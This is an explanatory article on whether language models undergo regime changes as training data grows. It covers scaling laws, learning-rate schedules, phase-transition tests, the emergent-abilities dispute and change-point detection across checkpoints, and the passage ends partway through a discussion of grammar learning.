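# Regime changes in language models as training data grows, and how hyperparameter sweeps map them

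## How language models are trained and what "more data" can mean

A language model is a computer program that reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to everything that might come next. Developers make one by showing it an enormous amount of text and adjusting its internal numbers as they go, a stage called pretraining. More text generally makes a better model. Researchers have not settled whether the improvement is only a matter of degree or whether models also go through regime changes, which are points where some measured property starts behaving differently. One way to look for these points is to train many models under slightly different settings and map where their behaviour differs. The phrase "more data" needs care in this work because people use it for at least four different things.

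### The parts of a training run

A model's *parameters*, or weights, are its adjustable numbers, and N is how many it has. A model processes text as *tokens*, which are short words or fragments of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens to split 16.2 billion words of web pages into 22.9 billion tokens. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The *next-token prediction loss*, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next, averaged over many positions. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 10 percent, the loss at that position is 2.3 nats, and it would be zero at 100 percent.

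Training proceeds in *steps*. At each step the model processes a *batch* of text, and an algorithm called the optimizer moves each parameter slightly in the direction that would lower the loss on that batch. The *batch size* is the number of tokens in the batch. The *learning rate* sets how far the parameters move. *Weight decay* shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so a weight stays large only if updates from the data keep offsetting the shrinkage.

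Batch size times the number of steps gives the *token budget*, D. The default run of Kaplan and colleagues used 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch for 250,000 steps, or about 131 billion tokens. Their dataset held 22.9 billion, so the run went over the same text nearly six times. Those repeats count toward the token budget but not toward *unique data*. Papers use D inconsistently, sometimes for the size of the dataset and sometimes for the number of tokens processed.

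The learning rate changes during a run. During *warmup*, it rises from near zero to a peak over the first few hundred or few thousand steps. A small experimental model in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025), with 210 million parameters and trained on 2.7 billion tokens, had 300 warmup steps out of 26,400. The production runs in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) had 2,000. The rate later falls during the *decay*, and the timing of the decay matters a great deal when comparing models trained on different amounts of data.

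Learning rate, batch size and weight decay are *hyperparameters*, settings that the developer picks before training starts. The *seed* is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the text. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. A *sweep* is a set of runs that covers chosen values of one or more hyperparameters. For example, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, compared sweeps of 4, 16, 64 and 256 configurations at each scale.

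### Two formulas

How much does more training help? Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted one equation to the losses at the end of training:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since text cannot be fully predicted. The term with N is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the term with D is the penalty for a finite amount of training. The equation is called the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model from the same project, and most researchers still use this form.

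Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the published plots and re-estimated the five constants, because the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, these constants give a loss of about 2.37 nats, including 0.36 from the model's limited size and 0.20 from its limited training. Doubling the tokens would lower the loss to 2.33, and using ten times as many would lower it to 2.26. A model of this size could not get below 2.17 with any amount of text.

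(The original constants put the same run at 2.36, almost the same place, but the floor for unlimited text at 2.05. Two fits can agree in the middle of the data and disagree about the far end. They also disagree about how to spend a fixed amount of computation, at about 70 tokens per parameter for the original constants and about 20 for the corrected ones. The second figure matches how Hoffmann's group actually trained Chinchilla, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that it survives different ways of counting the parameters.)

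The other formula estimates the amount of computation, C, that a run takes:

C = 6ND

Running a model with N parameters on one token takes about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Working backwards through the model to find the adjustments takes about twice that, for a total of about 6N per token. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in full for six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and the 6N estimate was within about 10 percent for all of them. The Tamil-language model in *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) processed 50 billion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²⁰ operations by the formula. The run took about six days and cost roughly 4,765 dollars in compute credits.

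The loss law has a known flaw: it adds the two penalties as if they were independent. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) measured how the benefit of more data depends on model size across a grid of several hundred runs. They found a dependence everywhere on the grid, whereas the additive law requires none. The law's errors reach several percent in the corners of the grid, where a tiny model gets a huge amount of text or the reverse. Their alternative raises the sum of the two penalties to a power k before adding E. They trained a second grid themselves, and on three large runs far outside its range, the alternative cut the average error from 5.17 percent to 0.70 percent.

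That episode is probably relevant to anyone looking for regime changes. Both equations describe a loss that falls smoothly across all values of N and D, so a regime change could only appear as a misfit. But the additive law also fits poorly at very high D even when nothing unusual has happened to the model.

### Four kinds of "more data"

Suppose someone reports that an ability appeared "with more data". They might have varied any of these:

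1. The checkpoint. A single run saves copies of itself at, say, 100 and 200 billion tokens, and the researcher tests both. One run supplies the whole series, so this is by far the cheapest comparison, and it is the usual one.
2. The token budget of a complete run. The researcher trains one model to 100 billion tokens and another from scratch to 200 billion, each with a learning-rate schedule of the right length. Hoffmann and colleagues did this four times for each model size, with run lengths that spanned a factor of 16.
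3. The pool of unique text. The number of training steps can stay the same while the number of distinct tokens goes up, so that the model meets each passage less often. Kaplan and colleagues varied their dataset from 22 million to 23 billion tokens.
4. The amount of one kind of text within a mixture. More of the batch comes from code, or from Wikipedia, and less from everything else, while the total stays put.

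In practice, a longer training run can add both new text and repeated text. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens came from six sources in fixed proportions. Wikipedia made up 1 percent, or 14 billion tokens, and because Wikipedia is small, the model went through all of it 3.4 times. Code from GitHub made up 4 percent, or 56 billion tokens, which covered only 13 percent of the code in the collection. If the run were twice as long with the same proportions, all the additional code would be new, but all the additional Wikipedia text would be repeated. Repeated text has its own effects on what a model learns.

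The Chinchilla law cannot distinguish these meanings of "more data", because it has a single variable for data, D. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models that had trained on little of their text more than once. They claim that their results carry over to other datasets, but limit that claim to training on a single pass. The law doesn't predict what happens when a model trains repeatedly on a fixed pool of text, or how its knowledge of chemistry changes when the share of chemistry papers goes up.

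### Why a checkpoint is not a shorter run

A checkpoint from halfway through a long run has processed as many tokens as the final model from a run half as long, but at different learning rates, so the two models should not be treated as equivalent.

The most common schedule for years has been *cosine decay*, in which the rate follows half a period of a cosine curve from its peak down to (usually) a tenth of the peak. Leaving warmup aside, the rate at step t of a run of T steps is

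rate(t) = peak × [0.55 + 0.45 × cos(πt/T)]

Halfway through, the cosine is zero and the learning rate is 55 percent of its peak. At the same token count, a run planned for half the length has finished, and its rate has fallen to 10 percent of the peak. The longer run's updates at its halfway checkpoint are therefore five and a half times as large as the shorter run's final updates, and they have been larger for most of training up to that point.

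*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) relays a useful picture of why larger parameter updates can leave the model worse off, in which the loss is a landscape with a long river valley. Progress along the valley floor is slow, so a high learning rate helps. But a high rate also throws the parameters from side to side up the steep walls, which keeps the model some way above the floor. Lowering the rate damps the sideways motion and lets the model settle. A checkpoint from the middle of a run may have travelled as far down the valley as a finished model, or further, and still have a higher loss because its learning rate has not yet been lowered.

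Hoffmann and colleagues found that a cosine schedule more than 25 percent longer than the run noticeably worsens the final loss, and that the loss partway through a long schedule is higher than a short run would reach with a schedule of the right length. *EvoLM* (2025) compared checkpoints taken at 20 and 40 billion tokens in a 160-billion-token run with complete runs of 20 and 40 billion. The checkpoints did worse on both general benchmarks and mathematics problems, which *EvoLM* attributes to the missing decay and to the repetition of data in the complete runs.

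This confound may have misled the field once already. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the computing power to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended raising both in equal proportion. They attributed part of the difference to the earlier use of one fixed schedule for every run, which made short training look worse than it is. A 2024 analysis by Porian and colleagues has since cast some doubt on that explanation. As Lourie and colleagues summarize it, the analysis traced the disagreement to how each group counted parameters, how long the warmup lasted and how well the small models were tuned.

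There is still a case for using checkpoints. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) found that fitting to whole training curves, not only their endpoints, predicts losses well, and recommends doing so. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) found that checkpoints sometimes make the fit more stable, depending on other choices in the procedure. According to *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025), however, applying the data law to intermediate steps introduces bias. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on larger ones, and found that decaying the learning rate cut the squared error of the predictions by 98 percent. Checkpoints seem usable for fitting a smooth curve, with corrections. Dating a sudden change is harder, because the amount of text and the learning rate change together during a run, and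 either might be the cause.

The *warmup-stable-decay* schedule avoids much of this problem. The learning rate rises, stays constant for most of the run, and falls only in a short final phase, the cooldown. The constant phase doesn't depend on when the run will end, so a developer can copy any checkpoint from it and decay only the copy while the main run continues. Each copy becomes a finished model with its own token budget. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) found that, for a 210-million-parameter model, a cooldown over the last 20 percent of steps matched the loss of a well-tuned cosine run almost exactly at several run lengths. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes the same branching in full production runs, after a trial of 500,000 steps (about 2 trillion tokens) in which long decays of this kind outperformed cosine.

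The loss also drops sharply when the cooldown starts, which can look very much like a regime change on a graph. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* reports that some benchmark scores for a 1-billion-parameter model jumped at the same moment, while others did not, for reasons that remain unclear. In one of the paper's experiments, the loss fell smoothly along a straight line between the weights before and after the cooldown, which suggests that the model was settling into the region it already occupied. The drop is harder to interpret when developers change other things at the same time. In *Agaram 2.5B*, the decay phase also introduced a new mix of text and increased the length of the passages from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, and the paper notes that the curve cannot show how much of the drop came from each change.

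Branching still leaves some dependence on the planned length. *Survey of Optimizers* points out that the best peak learning rate may depend on the token budget. If it does, a main run at one fixed rate suits some of its branches better than others.

### Why the question matters for safety

The loss is an average over a model's predictions at many positions in many texts. Kaplan and colleagues found that it followed power laws over more than six orders of magnitude, with no sign of deviation at the upper end. Particular abilities need not improve as smoothly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes one way that abrupt gains in individual skills can produce a smooth loss curve. If a model acquires many separate skills, each of them abruptly, and learns those that are rarer in the data later, the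 sudden drops in loss happen at different times and add up to a smooth decline.

The trouble for safety is in the forecasting. If a small addition of training can bring in a new ability, Barez and colleagues argue, then tests on an intermediate checkpoint offer limited assurance about the finished model, and scaling laws from small models offer limited insight into large ones. A developer might test for help with weapons at one trillion tokens, find nothing, and train on to two trillion with a false sense of security. (They call such changes "phase transitions", and use the term broadly for any qualitative shift, abrupt or not.)

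Researchers disagree about how often abilities appear suddenly, and some reported "emergent" abilities seem sudden only because of how researchers scored them. Still, Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39 percent of tasks improved predictably with scale. They also rely on the more reassuring finding that models with the same loss on the same training data have the same abilities, whatever their size or design. A developer who knows one model's abilities could then infer those of another at the same loss, but the finding would not help predict which abilities will appear at a loss no model has yet reached.

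## What counts as a regime change

To show that a model changed regime, a researcher varies one quantity, the *control parameter*, and measures another, the *order parameter*, which is small in one regime and large in the other. Both terms come from physics. In iron, temperature is the control parameter and magnetization is the order parameter. Magnetization is zero above about 770 degrees Celsius and grows as the iron cools below that point. For a language model, the control parameter could be any of the four kinds of "more data", the learning rate, or the number of parameters.

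A *regime* is a range of the control parameter over which the order parameter behaves in one way, and a *regime change* is any shift from one regime to another. These shifts can take several shapes that are easy to confuse on a graph, and papers on language models have called nearly all of them phase transitions.

### Five shapes of change

In a *crossover*, the measure moves from one level to another over a wide range, with no definite point where the old behaviour ends. Larger systems show the same rounded curve.

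A *bend* is a change in the slope of a power law. With logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line, and at a bend the line continues at a different angle. Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula for such curves in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). With one bend, it is

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

where x is the control parameter, y is a loss or error rate, and a is the floor that y approaches. Far below d, the square bracket is close to 1, so the excess over the floor falls as x^(−c₀). Far above d, it falls as x^(−c₀−c₁). The constant f sets the width of the bend, and a value near zero gives a sharp corner. Suppose c₀ is 0.1, c₁ is 0.2 and d is 10 billion tokens. Well before the bend, ten times as much data divides the excess loss by 1.26. Well after it, ten times as much data divides the excess by 2.

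Each extra bend adds three constants, so a formula with more bends always fits at least as well. A bend in a fit is therefore weak evidence of a regime change by itself. A bend can also seem necessary because the smooth law being fitted has the wrong form. This might happen with the Chinchilla law in the corners of the grid where Videau and colleagues found its largest errors.

At a *threshold*, the measure begins to climb from a baseline, often the score that guessing would give. The slope changes, but the value doesn't have to leap. At a *jump*, the value changes by a large amount between neighbouring measurements. Whether a change counts as a jump therefore depends on how close together the measurements are. If a developer saves a checkpoint every 40 billion tokens, a steady climb that takes 20 billion tokens will look like a jump.

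Physicists define a *phase transition* more strictly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) gives the standard distinction between two kinds. In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps, as when water freezes, and the two phases can coexist at the boundary. In a second-order transition, the order parameter grows continuously from zero, as the magnetization of iron does, but its fluctuations become very large at the transition point. *Scaling invariance* (2026), a physics paper, adds that the order parameter's response to a small change in the control parameter diverges at that point.

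Strictly, these definitions apply only to infinitely large systems. In a finite system, every curve is smooth when measured finely enough, so steepness alone can't distinguish a phase transition from a rapid crossover. The test is whether the change keeps getting sharper as the system grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the usual form of this test. Near a transition at λ_c, curves for systems of different sizes s should coincide when plotted against (λ − λ_c) · s^(1/ν), where ν is a constant. The width of the change then shrinks as s^(−1/ν), so if ν is 2, a system 100 times as large has a transition one tenth as wide. In a crossover, the width stops shrinking at some size.

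### Three of the shapes in one small model

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, worked out a case where the control parameter is the amount of training data. They studied *attention*, the part of a language model that sets how much each position in a text draws on every other position. Their network had a single attention layer and one task, to output the previous position's token at each position. Larger models need this copying step for *induction heads*, pairs of attention components that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text.

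The theory reduces the attention pattern to two order parameters. One measures how strongly the network attends to all positions equally, and the other measures how strongly it attends to the previous position alone. For each number P of training examples, Lavie and colleagues calculated which combination the data and the network's built-in biases favour most. They compared two versions of attention. *Softmax* attention, which most large language models use, turns the attention scores into positive weights that add up to one. *Linear* attention uses the scores as they are.

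With softmax attention, two solutions compete, one close to uniform attention and the other close to copying. More data favours the copying solution, which overtakes the uniform one at about 300 examples. At this first-order transition, the best solution switches from one to the other all at once, and the loss drops abruptly.

With linear attention, the network doesn't use the context at 20 examples, and by 100 it attends to every position equally. This change is a second-order transition, in which uniform attention grows continuously from zero. The loss then levels off for a while, and the copying pattern develops slowly, in a crossover. The same task and data can therefore produce an abrupt or a gradual change, depending on a single operation inside the network.

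Standard training runs and random sampling from the theoretical distribution both reproduced the predicted transition. But the theory describes which solution is most favoured in the limit of very large systems, not the path that training takes to reach it. A one-layer network trained on a synthetic task is also very different from a language model. Still, one of Lavie and colleagues' points applies to language models. How long a change takes cannot settle whether it is a phase transition, because crossovers have definite timescales too.

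### Testing whether a change sharpens

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied the physicist's test to *grokking*, in which a model starts to generalize to unseen examples long after it has memorized its training examples. They object to the common practice of fitting an S-shaped curve to one training run and claiming a transition.

Their models learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime p. The control parameter was the fraction of the p² possible sums in the training set. They used p as the size of the system and kept the network fixed, because they considered a wider or deeper network a different kind of system rather than a larger copy of the same one. For the order parameter, they measured how much the network's internal representations of held-out sums varied along each direction, then compared the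 five directions with the most variation to all the rest. The order parameter is low when the variation is spread out and high when a few directions account for most of it.

The first sweep covered 13 primes and 10 training fractions, with 50 copies trained for each combination, or 6,500 runs in total. As the prime p grew, the order parameter changed more steeply, and the change settled near one training fraction. Physicists locate transitions with a statistic that can be computed here from the spread of results across the 50 copies. The curves of this statistic for different primes crossed at a training fraction of about 0.39. The variation between copies also peaked near the boundary, and the peak's growth with p fitted a power law better than a curve that levels off. In a second sweep with larger primes and closer spacing, the power law's advantage was larger and the crossing was at 0.418.

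The result makes a crossover less likely but doesn't rule it out. Bi and colleagues tested only one simple formula for a peak that levels off, and the second sweep had only six primes. They also could not tell whether the transition is first-order. One statistic suggested that it is at the largest sizes, but a first-order transition should also make results bimodal across seeds near the boundary, and they found a single cluster.

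### Why a score makes a poor order parameter

Bi and colleagues and Zhao both advise against using test accuracy as the order parameter, although it would be simpler. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* does list test accuracy among the quantities that work on neural networks has used in place of magnetization.

If "the model entered a new regime" means only that its score went up, the regime change can't explain why the score went up. A score can also stay flat while something inside the model develops. Zhao describes tasks in which training gradually accumulates many correlations with the right answer, each too weak to raise accuracy by itself. Accuracy rises only once the output layer can combine them. The scoring rule can also make the score rise suddenly when the model itself has not changed suddenly.

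A small calculation shows the effect of a scoring rule. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the scorer uses *exact match*, which marks the whole answer wrong if any token is wrong. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Exact match on ten tokens | Expected correct answers out of 200 |
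|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 21 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 70 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 120 |

Suppose these rows are four models, each trained on several times as much text as the one before. The error rate per token falls from 50 percent to 20, 10 and 5, roughly halving each time, which is close to a power law. Exact match starts near zero, then climbs steeply. On a test of 200 questions, the first model would score zero about four times out of five, and a reader might conclude that it lacked the ability.

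The position of the apparent change depends on the length of the answer. A model gets half of all ten-token answers right when its accuracy per token reaches 93.3 percent. For answers of 100 tokens, it needs 99.3 percent. A researcher could move the supposed regime change to a much larger token budget just by writing longer questions. (Real tokens are not independent, since one early mistake in a sum can spoil every later digit, so p¹⁰ is only a guide.)

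Accuracy per token is a better measure here, but it still scores only the model's output. The claim of a regime change would be stronger with a measurement from inside the model, like the attention weights Lavie and colleagues measured, and evidence that disabling the mechanism removes the ability.

### Why the axis matters

The horizontal axis can mislead as well. The Pythia models, a public family of language models, trained for 143,000 steps. Suppose a measure of one of these models is 6 percent of the way to its final value at step 250, 20 percent at step 500, 50 percent at step 1,000, 80 percent at step 2,000 and 94 percent at step 4,000.

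On a linear axis, all of this takes place in the first 3 percent of the graph. On a page 15 centimetres wide, the rise from 20 to 80 percent covers about a millimetre and a half, so the curve looks like a vertical line followed by a long plateau. When the same data are plotted on a logarithmic axis that begins at step 1, the rise covers nearly two centimetres, and the curve is a gentle S in the middle of the page.

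A logarithmic axis also affects how abrupt a change looks, because it compresses the end of training. The last 43,000 steps take up 30 percent of a linear axis but only 3 percent of a logarithmic one, so a slow improvement over those steps would look gradual on the linear graph and abrupt on the logarithmic one.

Reporting the width of the change as a number is safer. In the example, the measure rose from 20 to 80 percent of its final value while the number of training steps quadrupled. The rise was short compared with the whole run, but it took three times as many steps as all the training before it. If larger models made the same rise over a factor of two in steps, and still larger ones over a factor of 1.4, the case for a phase transition would be much stronger, whatever the graph looked like.

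### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known argument about regime changes in language models began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which collected dozens of cases from earlier work. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores for such an ability stay near chance up to some scale, then rise well above chance. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters, a size that took about 2 × 10²² operations to train. Wei and colleagues called this kind of change a phase transition. This is the loose use of the term, since they did not test whether any change sharpened with size.

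They observe that small models score at chance and large models score well above it. They infer that the small models lack the ability, and therefore that nobody could have foreseen it by extrapolating from small models.

Few people dispute the scores, but the models tested are far apart in training computation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, and models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. The two groups differ in computation by a factor of at least 30, so scores could have risen gradually between them. The cases also provide little evidence about data in particular. Wei and colleagues plotted abilities against computation and parameters but not dataset size, because many developers had trained models of every size on the same number of examples.

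In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) disputed the inference that a model scoring at chance lacks the ability being tested. They argued that, for a fixed set of model outputs, the researcher's choice of metric produces the apparent emergence. A nonlinear metric such as exact match gives a sharp rise even when accuracy per token improves smoothly, as in the ten-token example. Nobody had claimed emergent abilities for models that process images, but according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, Schaeffer deliberately made one appear by scoring a vision model with a harsher metric. The experiment shows that the choice of metric is enough to produce apparent emergence, but not that it produced every case in the original collection.

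Wei and colleagues had already found some of the same evidence. On six of their emergent tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved across small models whose scores were still at chance. They considered the metric an incomplete explanation, partly because emergence also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require getting a long answer exactly right. This argument is weakened by the fact that a multiple-choice question scored as right or wrong also has a sharp cutoff, at the point where the correct option overtakes the others.

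Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave a stronger reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, and plotted the results against pretraining loss instead of model size. On eight of twelve tests, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam, and math word problems in English and in Chinese), all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

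They then rescored the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability that the model gave to the correct option showed the same threshold. The second metric was the *Brier score*, the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, where lower is better. It improved before the threshold, which seems to favour Schaeffer's side, but Du and colleagues point out that a model can improve its Brier score without knowing any answers. On a question with four options, a model that is fully confident in a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25 percent gets 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 just by learning not to be overconfident, and the models went below 0.75 only after the loss passed the threshold.

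This is good evidence that a scoring rule does not create every threshold. It is evidence of a threshold but not of a jump, because performance climbed gradually afterwards. Du and colleagues also did not look inside the models, so the order parameter is still a form of test score.

Loss is also an awkward control parameter, because a developer can't set it directly and a single threshold in loss corresponds to a different number of training tokens for each size of model. For example, under the corrected Chinchilla constants, a model with 32 billion parameters would reach a loss of 2.2 after about 40 billion tokens, one with 6 billion parameters after about 110 billion tokens, and one with 1 billion parameters after more than 20 trillion. A model with fewer than about 800 million parameters would never reach it.

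Those token counts don't apply to the models in the experiment. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with up to 6 billion parameters and up to 500 billion tokens, and all of them stayed near chance on the four tests. The loss depends on the tokenizer and the mix of text, so losses of 2.2 on two different corpora aren't equivalent. Du and colleagues acknowledge this and cite earlier work in which models trained on different text did not always learn better from examples in the prompt when their loss was lower.

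Another reply to Schaeffer is that the arithmetic is correct but irrelevant, because users often need the whole answer to be right. A phone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person, and a program with one wrong token may not run. For those users, the move from 0.001 to 0.60 in the ten-token example changes what the model is good for, even if nothing abrupt happened inside it. The same applies to a safety test of whether a model can write a working cyberattack.

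Schaeffer's argument makes sudden abilities less mysterious, but it doesn't make them easy to forecast. If accuracy per token improves smoothly, a developer could in principle extrapolate it and raise the result to the tenth power to predict exact match on ten tokens. But this magnifies small errors. Suppose the forecast is 0.95 per token and could be off by 0.02 either way. Exact match would then be between 48 and 74 percent on ten tokens, and between 0.07 and 4.8 percent on 100 tokens, a range of almost seventyfold. Wei and colleagues likewise found that the smooth improvement in loss did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

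### How many jumps make a smooth curve

The loss is an average, so abrupt gains in separate skills can produce a smooth curve, as in the *quantization model* of Michaud and colleagues (2023). As Zhao presents it, a language model learns many separate skills, each either present or absent. Skill i is needed for a fraction pᵢ of predictions, and the loss is roughly the sum of pᵢ over the skills the model has not yet learned.

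Suppose that pᵢ = 1/(i(i + 1)). The most common skill is needed for 1/2 of predictions, the next for 1/6, then 1/12, 1/20 and so on. These fractions add up to 1, and once the model has learned the first n skills, the fractions for the remaining skills add up to 1/(n + 1). Suppose also that the model acquires a skill all at once, after 1,000 examples that need it. It will then learn skill i after 1,000 × i(i + 1) predictions.

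| Skill learned | Predictions seen so far | Loss afterwards | Drop in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 12,000 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 90,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 99 | 9,900,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The first few drops would be obvious on a graph, but later ones merge into a curve on which a hundred times as much data divides the loss by about ten, a power law with an exponent of one half. When the model learns skill 99, it goes from failing every question that needs the skill to answering all of them correctly, yet the loss falls by only 1%, too little to distinguish from the normal noise in a loss curve. A test made up only of questions that need skill 99 would show a jump.

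Averaging can also create a change that none of the parts shows as clearly. Zhao gives the case of a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions. If half the questions are easy, and accuracy on them falls from 60 to 50 percent while accuracy on the hard ones rises from 20 to 30, the average stays at 40 percent. If accuracy on the easy questions then stops falling while accuracy on the hard ones keeps rising at the same pace, the average suddenly starts to rise. Separate curves for the two groups would show that the change came from the easy questions.

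The quantization model assumes that language models learn each skill suddenly. A smooth loss curve that fits it is not evidence for this assumption, because gradual learning can also produce power laws. To find out which is happening, researchers have to measure individual skills at many points in training, with scores that reflect partial progress.

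## Detecting a change in a series of checkpoints

A researcher who measures a model at many checkpoints has to decide whether the results come from one regime or several. Before any statistical analysis, they choose which checkpoints to save and what to measure, preferably something continuous, since right-or-wrong scoring can create a jump by itself. They also write down the smooth curve they would expect if the regime didn't change. They then test whether a curve with a break fits the results better than the smooth one. Finally, they repeat the process on other training runs, because a break that appears with only one seed may be an accident of that seed.

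The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely a statistical method can locate a change. Models change fastest early on, so developers often save early checkpoints close together and later ones further apart. The public Pythia checkpoints include steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512. If a change-point program places a break "at step 256" in this series, the change happened between steps 128 and 256.

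Each measurement is also noisy. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that gets half of them right on average will typically score about 1.6 percentage points above or below 50%. Using the same questions at every checkpoint makes comparisons between checkpoints less noisy, because much of this error is shared and cancels.

### Placing a break

Suppose a test gives these accuracies at ten checkpoints:

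0.50, 0.51, 0.49, 0.52, 0.50, 0.68, 0.71, 0.70, 0.72, 0.71

The mean is 0.604, and the squared differences from it add up to 0.101. Splitting the series after the fifth checkpoint and giving each half its own mean (0.504 and 0.704) reduces that sum to 0.0014.

One way to find this split is *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum. It subtracts the overall mean from each value, keeps a running total, and places the change point where that total is furthest from zero. Here the total falls from −0.104 at the first checkpoint to −0.500 at the fifth, then climbs back to zero at the tenth. Every series that isn't perfectly flat has such a point, so a separate test is needed to check whether it reflects a real change.

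*PELT*, short for pruned exact linear time, can find any number of breaks. It looks for the set of breaks with the lowest total cost:

cost = squared error within all segments + penalty × number of breaks

Without the penalty, the best solution would put every checkpoint in its own segment, with no error. PELT works through the series from left to right. For each checkpoint, it computes the lowest sum of error and penalties up to that point by trying every possible position for the last break and reusing the sums it has already computed. It also drops any position that can no longer be part of the best solution. This step is the "pruned" in the name, and it makes the method fast on long series.

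With a penalty of 0.01, the penalized objective for the example is 0.101 with no break, 0.0114 with one, and at least 0.0207 with two. PELT therefore returns one break, as it would for any penalty between about 0.0007 and 0.1. With a smaller penalty, it would also split off the sixth checkpoint, whose value of 0.68 is slightly lower than those after it.

### Why a smooth rise also has a break

Now suppose the accuracy rises by 0.025 at every checkpoint, from 0.50 to 0.725, with no abrupt change. Splitting the series in the middle still cuts the squared error from 0.052 to 0.0125, and CUSUM also puts the change point there. PELT approximates the slope with flat segments, so the number of regimes it finds depends on the penalty. It finds one break with a penalty of 0.01, two with 0.005 and four with 0.001.

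The error is in the comparison. Both methods ask whether a break is better than a constant, and for a model that is still learning, almost anything is better than a constant. The useful comparison is with a smooth trend:

| Description of the series | Squared error, first series | Squared error, steady rise |
|---|---|---|
| One constant level | 0.101 | 0.052 |
| Two levels with a break | 0.0014 | 0.0125 |
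| A straight line | 0.021 | 0 |

In the first series, fitting a break leaves about one fourteenth of the error that fitting a line does. The break has three adjustable numbers (two levels and a position) and the line has two, but that advantage is far too small to explain the difference. In the second series, the line fits perfectly, so the break is unnecessary.

The smooth trend may be a curve rather than a straight line. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, a researcher who fits a line on a linear axis may mistake the curvature for a break. Researchers can also fit a sloping line within each segment, which lets them model a steady rise without any breaks.

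Even the first series doesn't prove there was a jump, because a steep S-curve that rises entirely between the fifth and sixth checkpoints would fit it just as well.

### Two methods, two answers

In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) used change-point methods to study when a model learns grammar, and when it learns it wrongly. They trained a 12-layer model on a 100-million-word corpus and tested its checkpoints up to step 30,800, or about a billion tokens, on BLiMP. This benchmark has 67 categories of 1,000 sentence pairs each, and each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. For each category, they compared the model's total *perplexity* on the grammatical sentences with its total on the ungrammatical ones. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is lower for sentences to which the model assigns a higher probability.

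The categories were sorted by comparing the model's preferences in the first 30 percent of the checkpoints with those in the last 30 percent. In 34 categories, the model favoured the grammatical sentences in both periods. In nine, it switched from favouring the ungrammatical sentences to favouring the grammatical ones, and in none did it switch the other way. In 24, it favoured the ungrammatical sentences in both periods.

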